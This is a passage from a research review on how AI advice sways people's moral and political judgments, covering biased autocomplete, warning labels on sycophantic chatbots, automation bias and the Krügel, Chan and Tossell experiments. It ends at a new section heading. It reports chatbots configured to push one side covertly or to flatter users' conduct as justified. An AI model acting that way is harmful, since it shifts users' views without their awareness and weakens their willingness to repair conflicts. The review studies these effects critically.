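Researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere have carried out part of such an experiment. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote short essays on political and social questions in a word processor. Some of them saw suggestions for continuing their sentences from an AI system that the researchers had instructed to favour one side.

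*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 participants wrote about standardized tests in education. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that offered suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Afterwards, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who had written alone. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggestions.

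Another group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing, which had a weaker effect than the live suggestions. A rater who reads a system's finished answer is more like the people who read the list, so half a point probably overestimates the effect on her, unless she also writes a justification with the system's help.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, recorded attitudes weeks before the writing session, so the researchers could compare people's views before and after instead of relying on what people thought they would have said. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and this time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. Participants who wrote with the AI moved from their earlier positions toward the AI's, while those who wrote without it didn't move. The death penalty and voting rights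 are plainly moral questions, though the choices are less stark than in the trolley dilemmas.

Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. As in the trolley experiment, the average shift doesn't show how many people moved. If one person in four moved two points and the other three stayed where they were, the average would shift by half a point and most of the denials would be true. Participants' opinions of the suggestions are better evidence that they were unaware, because the researchers knew that the suggestions were one-sided. About three-quarters of the people who received them called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. One-sided suggestions can be reasonable but not balanced, and people who don't see that a text is one-sided have no particular reason to look for its effect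 on them.

If people are swayed because they don't notice the bias, pointing it out should help. In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have reduced belief in misinformation.

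Williams-Ceci told Dolan that several mechanisms are possible and that the experiments weren't designed to distinguish them. Writers may change their stated attitude to match what they have just written, infer their attitude from it, or be thinking mainly of the AI's arguments. None of these requires writers to trust the assistant, which might be why telling people not to trust it had so little effect. She also wondered whether warnings need to appear on screen at the same time as the biased suggestions.

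### Warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot

A warning that stays on the screen doesn't seem to work much better. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on a chatbot that takes the user's side. In earlier experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with such a chatbot became less willing to repair the conflict. Some US legislators have proposed warning labels as a remedy for such harms.

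The researchers recruited 2,800 people through the website Prolific and analysed the answers of 2,610. Each participant picked a real conflict from their own life, such as one about leaving someone out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Only the banner above the chat differed between groups. One group saw no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth read the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

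Participants then rated the chatbot and said how far they thought they were in the right and whether they should apologize or otherwise make amends. The table gives the main results as differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | "This chatbot is AI" | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
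| Moral trust in the chatbot | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

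Telling people that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. This fits the trolley experiments, in which ChatGPT's advice kept most of its influence when people were told where it came from. Both sycophancy warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither reliably changed what people thought about their own conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues call this a gap between perception and influence, and warn that labels may give a false sense of protection.

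The gap is less certain than the paper's title suggests. The warnings reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief in being right by 0.08 or 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, although only the first was statistically significant. Before collecting the data, the researchers also decided to treat a label as having no meaningful effect on users' susceptibility only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15. Of the four results for the two sycophancy warnings, only the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair the conflict meets that standard. The other three are inconclusive.

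The experiment rules out a large benefit from the labels, since even the most favourable end of any of these intervals is only a fifth of a standard deviation. We can't estimate from it what share of the chatbot's influence the labels might have removed, because everyone talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, with no neutral one for comparison.

The longer warning had no effect on participants' judgments, but it lowered their ratings of the quality of the chatbot's responses by 0.14 standard deviations, even though the chatbot had the same instructions in every group. If raters react in the same way, a warning could lower a system's score without reducing its influence on their judgments. However, these participants were discussing their own quarrels, and people may find it harder to discount flattery about their own conduct than a verdict about strangers in a trolley problem. Ibrahim and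 colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery affected people's behaviour even when they recognized that it was insincere.

They suggest several reasons for the weak results. The warnings didn't change how understood and cared for people felt during the conversation, and that feeling may be why sycophancy influences them. People may also have accepted that chatbots flatter users but assumed that this applied to other users, much as the trolley participants expected others to be swayed more than themselves.

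To correct for an influence, a reader has to know its size as well as its direction. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates conversations between a sycophantic chatbot and a perfectly rational user. A simulated user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic, still sometimes becomes confident of something false, though far less often than a user who doesn't suspect it. Warnings help real people less than they would help a perfect reasoner, because a banner doesn't tell people how far their own opinion has moved, and in conversation they may not realize that anyone is trying to move it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for instance, people rated a chatbot instructed to shift their moral views as just as likable as a neutral one.

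### Warnings that did reduce influence

Other warnings have worked, at least on questions with right answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments with medical decisions. In the first, the researchers described the AI's reliability to people either as an accuracy rate or as a risk of error. Emphasizing the risk made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations or pick up the AI's biases.

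It would be hard to give raters of moral advice a warning like that. Evaluators can't tell raters that a system gets 20% of its dilemmas wrong, because the raters are there to find out how good its verdicts are. Evaluators could only say that the system might be wrong, which is closer to the general warnings that failed.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also found an effect. ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of factual misconceptions when the researchers had led them to see it as politically biased. These participants had a motive to resist because they could see the chatbot as siding with the other party. A warning that a system leans toward utilitarian answers, for example, might not give most raters a similar motive. It might work for committed Kantians, but they may already be hard to persuade of utilitarian answers.

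*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested a less intrusive approach, presenting the AI to writers as something that may have values of its own. As the title indicates, people then relied on it less. But relying less on an AI's text may not protect a writer's opinions. In the autocomplete experiment, even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their attitudes.

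Making people more distrustful can also do harm. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* summarizes an experiment by the psychologists Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse. In image classification, an experimenter can detect this harm by counting how much good advice people reject. Nobody can do that count for moral dilemmas, so a panel that has become more sceptical might look more independent when it is just ignoring good arguments.

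### Does AI literacy training help?

Krügel and colleagues didn't expect transparency to be enough. The best remedy they could think of was better digital literacy, which would help people understand the limits of AI systems. For example, they suggested that users ask the chatbot for arguments on the other side. In a follow-up, they added that people also need "ethical literacy", because someone with firm moral convictions will be less inclined to adopt a chatbot's.

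Experiments on AI literacy have had mixed results, and they mostly involve school subjects. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. Before starting, 19 students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, and the other 17 read only a short general introduction.

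The students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.236). But they also rejected 37% of the correct answers, compared with 19% (p = 0.025). So the text seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them much better at telling when it was wrong. With only 36 students, the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit. Puppart and Aru also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake.

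Other kinds of training may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. But Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance more when they used ChatGPT. This is a correlation, not an effect of training, but it suggests that knowing more about AI doesn't automatically make people better at judging their own performance.

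All of these studies used tasks with right and wrong answers. No study appears to have tested whether AI literacy training reduces the influence of AI advice on moral judgment. Such a test would be simple to run. Researchers could train half of the participants, randomly assign everyone advice for or against the sacrifice, and see whether the two kinds of advice produce a smaller difference in judgments among the trained participants. The test would not rely on self-knowledge, since nobody would have to say whether they felt influenced.

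Teaching people how chatbots work may not be enough. Such training mainly teaches them that a chatbot can be wrong, and a reader can accept that while still finding its argument about the footbridge dilemma convincing. Asking for opposing arguments seems more promising, because it changes what people read and doesn't depend on them noticing their own bias.

The survey in the park offers a little evidence about ethical literacy. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions were no more likely than anyone else to notice the reversed statements. Politically active people were better at noticing reversals on current issues than on abstract principles, which Hall and colleagues attribute to their direct involvement in those issues. If the same applies to advice from a chatbot, a rater's confidence in her principles would be a poor sign that she can resist it, and having already thought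 about the particular question would be a better one.

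## Is following a machine's moral advice automation bias?

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over pilots' work, such as planning fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults. The aviation industry had introduced these computers to reduce human error, and they did, but they also led to a new kind of error. *Automation Bias*, which Mosier and Skitka wrote with colleagues, defines automation bias as errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot reads the computer's message and doesn't check the instruments.

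The errors take two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, either without checking it or despite contradictory information. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that produced both. In a simple flight simulator, eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response and what to do. Skitka's team warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and other instruments were always right.

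For six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. People who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while people working without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and people followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

These students estimated that the aid caught 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%, so they didn't think it was infallible. They also did better overall than the students without it, with 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. Relying on a machine can therefore improve performance on average and still cause errors that a glance at the instruments would have prevented.

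Not everyone uses the term for both forms. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that the two overlap, because both depend on how people divide their attention between the machine and everything else. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias simply as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

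Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). Under amendments that entered into force in July 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

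### What the two errors look like in moral advice

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a nurse should tell a patient's wife about his diagnosis. The system's answer is yes, because families cope better when they know what is happening. But in the scenario, the patient asked the nurse not to tell anyone. A rater who agrees with the system without going back to the scenario has made a commission error. There may be a good case for telling the wife despite the patient's request, but the rater hasn't considered that request.

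As an example of an omission error, suppose a woman asks an AI system whether to move her father into a care home. The system discusses his safety, her job and the cost, but not her brother, who lives in their father's house and would have to leave if the family sold it to pay the fees. A rater scoring how well the answer covers the relevant considerations reads the ones it lists, finds them all sensible and gives it full marks. The rater might well have noticed the brother if she had thought about the case herself before reading the answer.

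Omission errors may be the more serious problem for a panel. A rater can see a bad reason and object to it, but if the system leaves out the brother, nothing on the screen prompts her to think of him. We can learn very little about this kind of error from the trolley experiments, because their dilemmas are so short that a reader can hardly overlook anyone.

### What counts as an error when there is no answer key

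The word "bias" implies an error. The students in the simulator made one when they followed the aid over gauges they knew were right. A rater has no gauge that shows whether the man on the footbridge should be pushed. If she approves of pushing him after reading a chatbot's answer, calling this automation bias could just be a disapproving way of saying that the answer persuaded her.

Researchers can get around this by asking whether a person reached her judgment in a defensible way, without asking whether it is correct. There are at least three standards they could use:

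- Random or contradictory advice. If experimenters choose the direction of the advice by chance, a judgment that changes with it depends on something arbitrary.
- An unreliable adviser. Someone with good evidence that an adviser is unreliable should give its verdicts less weight. If she gives them just as much weight as before, she has made a mistake, whatever the right verdict is.
- A planted flaw. Experimenters can put a mistake into an argument, such as a contradiction or a false statement about the scenario. Someone who accepts the argument has made an error even if its conclusion happens to be right.

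Whether random advice makes people's verdicts less accurate depends on how many would have been right without it. Suppose 80% of people would reach the right verdict unaided, and a fifth of those who disagree with the advice they get switch to it. Right advice would raise the share who are right to 84% and wrong advice would lower it to 64%, so if half of the people get each, the average falls to 74%. But if only 50% would have been right unaided, the share becomes 60% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice, and the average is still 50%. So on a question that divides people evenly, random advice can change many verdicts without making people less accurate overall.

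### Why raters should be open to persuasion

Changing your mind when you hear a good argument isn't a fault. If no argument could change a rater's mind, she would be a poor judge, because she would only be scoring how closely each system agreed with her and could never discover that a system had reasoned better than she had.

One way to be influenced is through what philosophers call moral deference, which means believing that something is right or wrong because someone else says so, without seeing why. People often defer about facts, as when they take a pharmacist's word about a dose. Many philosophers think deference is worse in ethics, because a good person should understand the reasons for what she does and not just do the right thing. Others reply that it can be wise to trust a friend with better judgment, especially if you know your own is unreliable.

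Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, apply this debate to machines. They object to what they call exhaustive enhancement, in which people improve their conduct by obeying a machine that supposedly reasons better than they do. Designers would have to agree on a moral theory for the machine, and it could malfunction. It would also hinder moral progress, because a machine built on nineteenth-century values could have preserved that era's views about slavery.

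Their argument most relevant to raters is a dilemma about trust. People who can't tell right from wrong can't check whether the machine can, so they would be following it on blind faith. Those who can tell may get out of practice and lose confidence in their own judgment if they hand their decisions over. Either way, obeying the machine doesn't make them better at moral reasoning.

Lara and Deckers also argue that computers can't make moral judgments, but this argument is less convincing now. They imagine a man on an island who finds animals that look like mussels and decides to cook them. If the animals spoke to him, he might be moved to change his mind, but Lara and Deckers expect that a computer would still advise him to treat them as mussels. A current chatbot would very likely recognise that talking mussels are a special case. That wouldn't settle whether it has any real moral sensitivity,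 but the argument about blind faith doesn't depend on whether it does.

They also criticize a milder proposal, in which the user ranks her own values and the machine works out what those values imply. The user can accept the result without understanding how it follows from her values, and she has little reason to question the values themselves.

Instead, they propose a machine that behaves like Socrates. The user gives her own answer first. The machine then asks whether the facts support it, whether its concepts are clear, whether the argument is valid and whether it fits with her other judgments. It could also warn her that she is short of sleep. The user always makes the final decision. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*, adds that AI would be better than human teaching only if it strengthened people's ability to reflect and decide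 for themselves. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) similarly rejects a moral oracle, because building one would require us to already know many things we are still working out. It suggests using AI mentors in moral education.

A Socratic machine could still push users toward a utilitarian answer, without recommending anything, if it kept asking about the five people on the track and never about the man on the bridge. Most systems under evaluation aren't Socratic and instead state a verdict and defend it. But the distinction between deferring and understanding is still useful for judging raters. A rater who can only repeat the verdict has deferred, whereas one who can explain the argument, answer an obvious objection to it and apply it to a similar case has learned something, even if the argument came from a machine.

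### Which standard survives this objection

Experiments with contradictory advice show that people were influenced, but not that anyone was at fault. Readers who each saw a good argument for only one side may reasonably change their minds. A bare verdict gives no argument, but a reader who doesn't know it was chosen at random may still reasonably treat it as an expert's opinion.

The influence still distorts a panel's score, but that is a problem with the measurement, and calling it automation bias wrongly blames the rater.

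When an adviser gives only a verdict, its reliability is the only reason to follow it, so ignoring evidence that it is unreliable is an error. Ignoring that evidence isn't necessarily an error when the adviser also gives an argument. A habitual liar can write a valid proof, and a reader who checks the steps doesn't need to trust the author. This exception may cover few cases, since Krügel and colleagues found that people accepted ChatGPT's advice as readily without an argument as with one.

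Of the three standards, only the planted flaw fully withstands the objection. A rater can be open to good arguments without accepting bad ones, so she can spot the flaw and still be persuaded by the rest of the answer. This standard also covers omission errors, because experimenters can remove a stakeholder from an otherwise good answer and see which raters notice.

Researchers can test for automation bias by checking whether raters miss a flaw in a machine's moral advice, but the flaw has to be one that people of any moral outlook would recognise. For example, the advice might say that a patient never asked for secrecy when he did. Relying on a feeling of disgust wouldn't qualify, because some philosophers think such feelings are evidence. Raters can also miss a flaw because they are tired or careless, so a missed flaw isn't enough to show automation bias. Researchers would also need a comparison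 group, like the one in Skitka's study that worked without the aid. For instance, they could check whether people miss the same flaw less often when they believe another person wrote the text.

The main experiments on AI advice in moral decisions used random advice, contradictory advice or a dubious adviser rather than planted flaws, so their results need to be read with the objection in mind.

### Advice from an algorithm that imitates criminals

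Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, tested whether people discount an adviser when they have reason to distrust it. In March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they recruited 2,017 US residents for three online experiments. Each participant had to choose between helping a friend and helping a stranger. Some played recruiters choosing between two job applicants, a friend to whom they felt an obligation and a stranger who was the better candidate. Others played prosecutors deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or health officials with one place to fill on a kidney waiting list.

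An adviser then stated whether it was ethically acceptable to favour the friend, without giving any argument about the case. Participants also read that nobody would find out whether they had followed the advice. They rated how far they agreed that they would choose the stranger, using a slider that ran from 0 to 100.

The three experiments differed in what participants read about the adviser. One algorithm imitated decisions based on the moral judgments of impartial human advisers. Nobody knew what a second algorithm based its advice on. A third imitated decisions based on the judgments of convicted criminals. For comparison, some participants had a human adviser, either impartial or a convicted criminal. The table counts a slider position below 50 as a decision for the friend.

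| Adviser | Chose the friend when told it was acceptable | Chose the friend when told it was unacceptable | Average shift on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm imitating impartial advisers | 34% | 20% | 12.8 |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% | 11.0 |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% | 17.5 |
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% | 16.0 |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% | 1.6 (not significant) |

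Participants ignored advice from the human criminal but followed the algorithm that imitated criminals about as much as they followed an impartial person. This algorithm appeared to have a larger effect than the one trained on impartial advisers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The group advised by a human criminal makes this good evidence. As Krügel and colleagues acknowledge, criminals don't necessarily have bad moral judgment, since a person can know what is right and do something else. So if the experiment had included only the algorithm, following it might have been reasonable. But people gave the criminal's advice no weight, so by their own standards, they should apparently have been suspicious of an algorithm that copied criminals. The advice was also a verdict without reasons, so they can't say that a good argument persuaded them.

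Participants may have had some excuse for following the algorithm. A convicted criminal might have his own motives for encouraging a recruiter to favour a friend, whereas an algorithm that imitates many criminals wouldn't necessarily have any. Participants may also have ignored the description because they doubted that anyone would build such a strange adviser. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people wanted an easy way out of an uncomfortable choice, so they assumed the algorithm was trustworthy. That would be an error, but one caused as much by wishful thinking as by trust in machines.

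The comparison between the two criminal advisers also has a weakness, because the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to an adviser. They collected the answers about the algorithm first and those about the human criminal afterwards. Men made up nearly two-thirds of the participants with the human criminal, but only about two-fifths of those with the algorithm. Adjusting for sex, age and several attitudes hardly changed the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured.

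As in the later ChatGPT experiment, the analysis excluded anyone who failed a comprehension question after making their decision. The researchers excluded only 21% of participants here, so the exclusions could distort the results much less than in the later experiment.

In a seminar, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) described the human in the loop, a person who makes or approves the final decision, as "a placebo rather than a panacea". This is a bit too strong for these results, because most people in every group still chose the stranger, even when the adviser said it was fine to favour the friend. The advice shifted a minority of decisions, and a person who resists it most of the time is still doing some good. However, the experiments show that describing an algorithm's dubious origins isn't enough to make people discount its advice.

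### Random feedback about people's own values

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to a pure test of whether people follow something random. They told people what an AI system had supposedly found out about their values, but there was no AI system, and the researchers had picked the statement at random. The statement didn't recommend any decision.

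Participants chose which of two 40-year-old patients should get a donor kidney. One could expect to live longer after the transplant, and the other had more children to support. The researchers measured how often each participant chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices and then read that they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependents. When they made the same ten choices again in a different order, their answers hardly changed. They may already have settled on a rule, which would have been easy because one patient in every pair had 20 years to live and no dependents.

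Chan and colleagues then gave the feedback before the choices and made it more pointed by telling participants that they cared more about one feature than the other. To make this believable, they first had participants answer 14 questions about how to allocate kidneys. The analysis covered 322 people in the second experiment and 369 in the third, which added feedback that supposedly came from a test by "expert psychologists". The table shows how often people chose the patient with the longer life expectancy.

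| Feedback | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | Not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependents | Not tested | 42% |

The evidence that the AI feedback had any effect is weak. In the second experiment, the 11-point rise after feedback about life expectancy just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), even with a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. In the third, the rise was only 5 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Feedback about dependents had no detectable effect in either experiment. Only the psychologists' feedback about life expectancy had a clear effect (p < 0.001), which was significantly larger than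 the effect of the same feedback from the AI.

Two other groups in the second experiment had to say immediately whether they agreed with the AI's assessment. People who disagreed tended to choose the opposite of what it had described. For example, those who denied caring more about dependents chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 81% of the time. People who already cared more about life expectancy would both reject the assessment and choose that patient, so the pattern isn't necessarily a backlash against the AI. Chan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

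The feedback contained no argument, so participants who followed it can't have been persuaded by one. But following it wasn't necessarily foolish. Participants had just answered questions about their values and had no reason to suspect that the researchers were lying about the results. Someone unsure of what she thinks might sensibly take a test result into account, and doing so would be an error only in the sense that the result was false.

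The effect was weak compared with the large shifts in the trolley experiments. One likely reason is that "you care about life expectancy" is a description of a person, not advice about what to do. With only 60 to 80 people in most groups, the experiments could also have missed a moderate effect. And people may have trusted an AI system's insight less in 2020 than they would now. The results don't support a general claim that people will accept anything about morality that comes from a machine.

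### A robot adviser for military cadets

These participants all met their adviser once, for a few minutes. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had worked with their adviser for three months. As part of a course, 62 US military cadets carried out simulated command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and analysed threats. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets, chosen at random, and a person for the other 21.

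At the end, the cadets considered an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. They had five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers would save all the civilians, but about 6 million people would die. Sacrificing all the civilians would save all the soldiers, and about 4 million people would die. The other three options were compromises between these two.

The cadets first chose by themselves. Their assistant then advised them in writing to minimize total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the same assistant advised them to minimize civilian deaths, which favoured the opposite end of the scale, and they chose a third time.

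After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, including 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human. Tossell and colleagues conclude that the robot was as effective as a person, but with groups this small, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points.

When the advice reversed, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again, and about half of the 30 ended up back where they had started. They may have been obeying an adviser that had just contradicted itself, or they could have been returning to their own view, since most cadets had initially leaned toward protecting civilians and the new advice gave them a reason to do so again. A return to their own view is a weaker explanation for why about a third of all the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had been at the start, while only one finished less protective.

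The study had no group that answered three times without advice, and everyone received the two recommendations in the same order. Some of the changes may therefore have come from being asked repeatedly. But everyone who changed their answer in the last round moved toward the new advice, which would be very unlikely if they were changing their minds at random.

The cadets also explained their answers. Some were suspicious of the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Cadets said they were simply following the adviser in no more than 8% of the explanations at either stage. In most, they referred to the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duties of soldiers. Tossell and colleagues take this as a sign that the advice changed how cadets weighed these considerations rather than making them obey without thinking.

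That may be right, and if so, many of the changes came from the kind of persuasion defended in the objection. But the advice also gave the cadets a reason they could write down. A cadet who had deferred to the robot could cite the lower death toll to justify her new answer, perhaps without realising she had deferred.

A deliberate error in the robot's advice would have helped to separate the two. The cadets could see the approximate death toll for every option. If the robot had recommended one of the 5-million options as the one with the fewest deaths, any cadet who followed it for that reason would have overlooked a figure on the page. That would be a mistake no matter how much a soldier's life should count against a civilian's.

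## Do people follow the reasons or the machine, and when do they resist?

The cadets' explanations couldn't show whether the robot persuaded them or they obeyed it and found a reason afterwards. Experimenters can learn more by giving some people advice without reasons and seeing whether it still changes their judgment.

A chatbot's moral advice could influence people in at least three ways. Readers may find its arguments convincing. They may defer to it because they think a computer is objective, with no feelings or interests to distort its answer. Or they may want relief from a painful choice and accept any answer that ends it. These explanations predict different results:

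| Explanation | Advice without reasons should be | Naming a different source should | Influence should be greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by argument | Much weaker | Make little difference | When the argument is new to the reader |
| Deference to an objective source | About as strong | Make a large difference | When the reader trusts the adviser |
| Relief from a hard choice | About as strong | Make little difference | In the most painful dilemmas |

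More than one of them can be true, since an argument may convince one reader while another is just glad to have an answer.

### Advice with and without a justification

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel and colleagues report that their May 2023 footbridge experiment gave some participants an argument with the advice and others only the recommendation. They also varied the direction of the advice and its named source, with two versions of each, which made eight groups of roughly 160 people.

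Approval differed greatly between opposite kinds of advice, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or the moral advisor. But participants followed advice from either source no more readily when it came with an argument.

Removing ChatGPT's arguments didn't weaken its influence, which suggests that people weren't following its reasons. They also don't seem to have been deferring to a machine's objectivity, because a human advisor had at least as much influence. Krügel and colleagues therefore prefer the third explanation, that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. They put this more cautiously in the published version, *Justification optional*, writing that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma". They don't think the problem is specific to chatbots, but they worry that chatbots make it worse by making advice on almost any issue easy to get.

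The experiment is good evidence that advice doesn't need an argument to influence people, but weaker evidence that arguments make no difference. By a rough calculation, if the groups were about equal in size, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point change in the gap. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't recall the advice, as they had in 2022. If people who dismiss a recommendation given without an argument also tend to forget it, the exclusions would make such recommendations look more effective than they are.

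In the footbridge dilemma, readers can also easily supply the argument themselves. Someone who reads only "you should push him" knows from the scenario that pushing saves five people. The recommendation may draw her attention to that reason and persuade her, even though the advice doesn't state it. An experiment with a less obvious argument would better test whether reasons matter.

The evidence for the relief theory is indirect, because it rests mainly on ruling out the alternatives. Researchers could test the theory by letting some participants decline to judge the dilemma. If people follow advice to avoid making a choice, those who can decline should follow it less. The theory also predicts strong effects in painful dilemmas, which fits the American footbridge results but not Ikeda's Japanese experiment, where advice had no detectable effect on judgments of the footbridge dilemma.

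### An AI voice in place of a unanimous group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer. Many people went along with the group. Venerina and colleagues adapted this design for their Moscow study and found that the AI's reasons made a large difference, which seems to contradict the result from Krügel and colleagues.

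Participants rated actions, such as pushing a man off a bridge, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (absolutely necessary). Except for a control group, they first heard answers from people on a video call, from an AI voice that gave no reasons, or from an AI voice that gave a sentence or two of reasoning, such as "From the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives." Participants answered aloud and then wrote an answer on their own form.

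| Source of the answers | Average score on the conformity index | Spoken answers that differed from the written ones |
|---|---|---|
| People on a video call | 1.12 | 56% |
| AI voice with brief reasons | 1.23 | 2.6% |
| AI voice without reasons | 1.56 | 0.8% |

Venerina and colleagues interpret a lower score as more conformity. On that reading, the AI that gave reasons influenced people more than the AI that didn't (p = 0.001), and its influence didn't differ significantly from the human group's (p = 0.60).

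### Which way the conformity index runs

The index measures the average distance between a participant's ratings and a set of "predicted" ratings. According to the paper, the predicted ratings came from the control group, whose answers the script was supposed to contradict, so it is unclear what a higher score means.

For example, people who answer alone might usually rate pushing the man at 2, while the AI voice rates it at 5. A participant who ignores the voice and answers 2 matches the control group but is three points from the voice's rating. If the index measures distance from the control group, her score of zero would count as perfect conformity, although the voice had no effect on her. The AI without reasons would then have moved people furthest from their usual answers, and the human group would have moved them least, which is the reverse of what the researchers conclude.

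The predicted ratings are more likely the scripted ones. The researchers wanted a script that mostly contradicted participants' moral views, and they used the control group to learn those views, so the script did "come from" the control group in a sense. Their interviews also support this reading. People who had heard the AI without reasons tended to dismiss it, and one called it "a soulless machine". People who had heard its reasons more often described it as knowledgeable.

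But the researchers interviewed only some of the participants, and they present the interviews as illustrations. They also don't specify whether the index uses spoken or written answers, which matters a great deal for the human group. Their accounts of the script conflict too, because they describe the scripted answers as deontological in the methods section, meaning the answers followed moral rules rather than consequences, but describe the AI's reasoning as moving people toward utilitarian answers in the discussion. Their ranking is probably right, but it needs confirmation from the raw data or a replication.

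Even if the ranking is right, the experiment doesn't establish that an AI with reasons is as influential as a group. Their scores differed by about 0.11, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.4, which is more than the difference between the AI with reasons and the AI without them. Each condition had only 41 or 42 people. The paper also gives no index score for the control group, so we can't tell how far any of the three sources moved people from the answers they would have given alone.

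### What people said aloud and what they wrote

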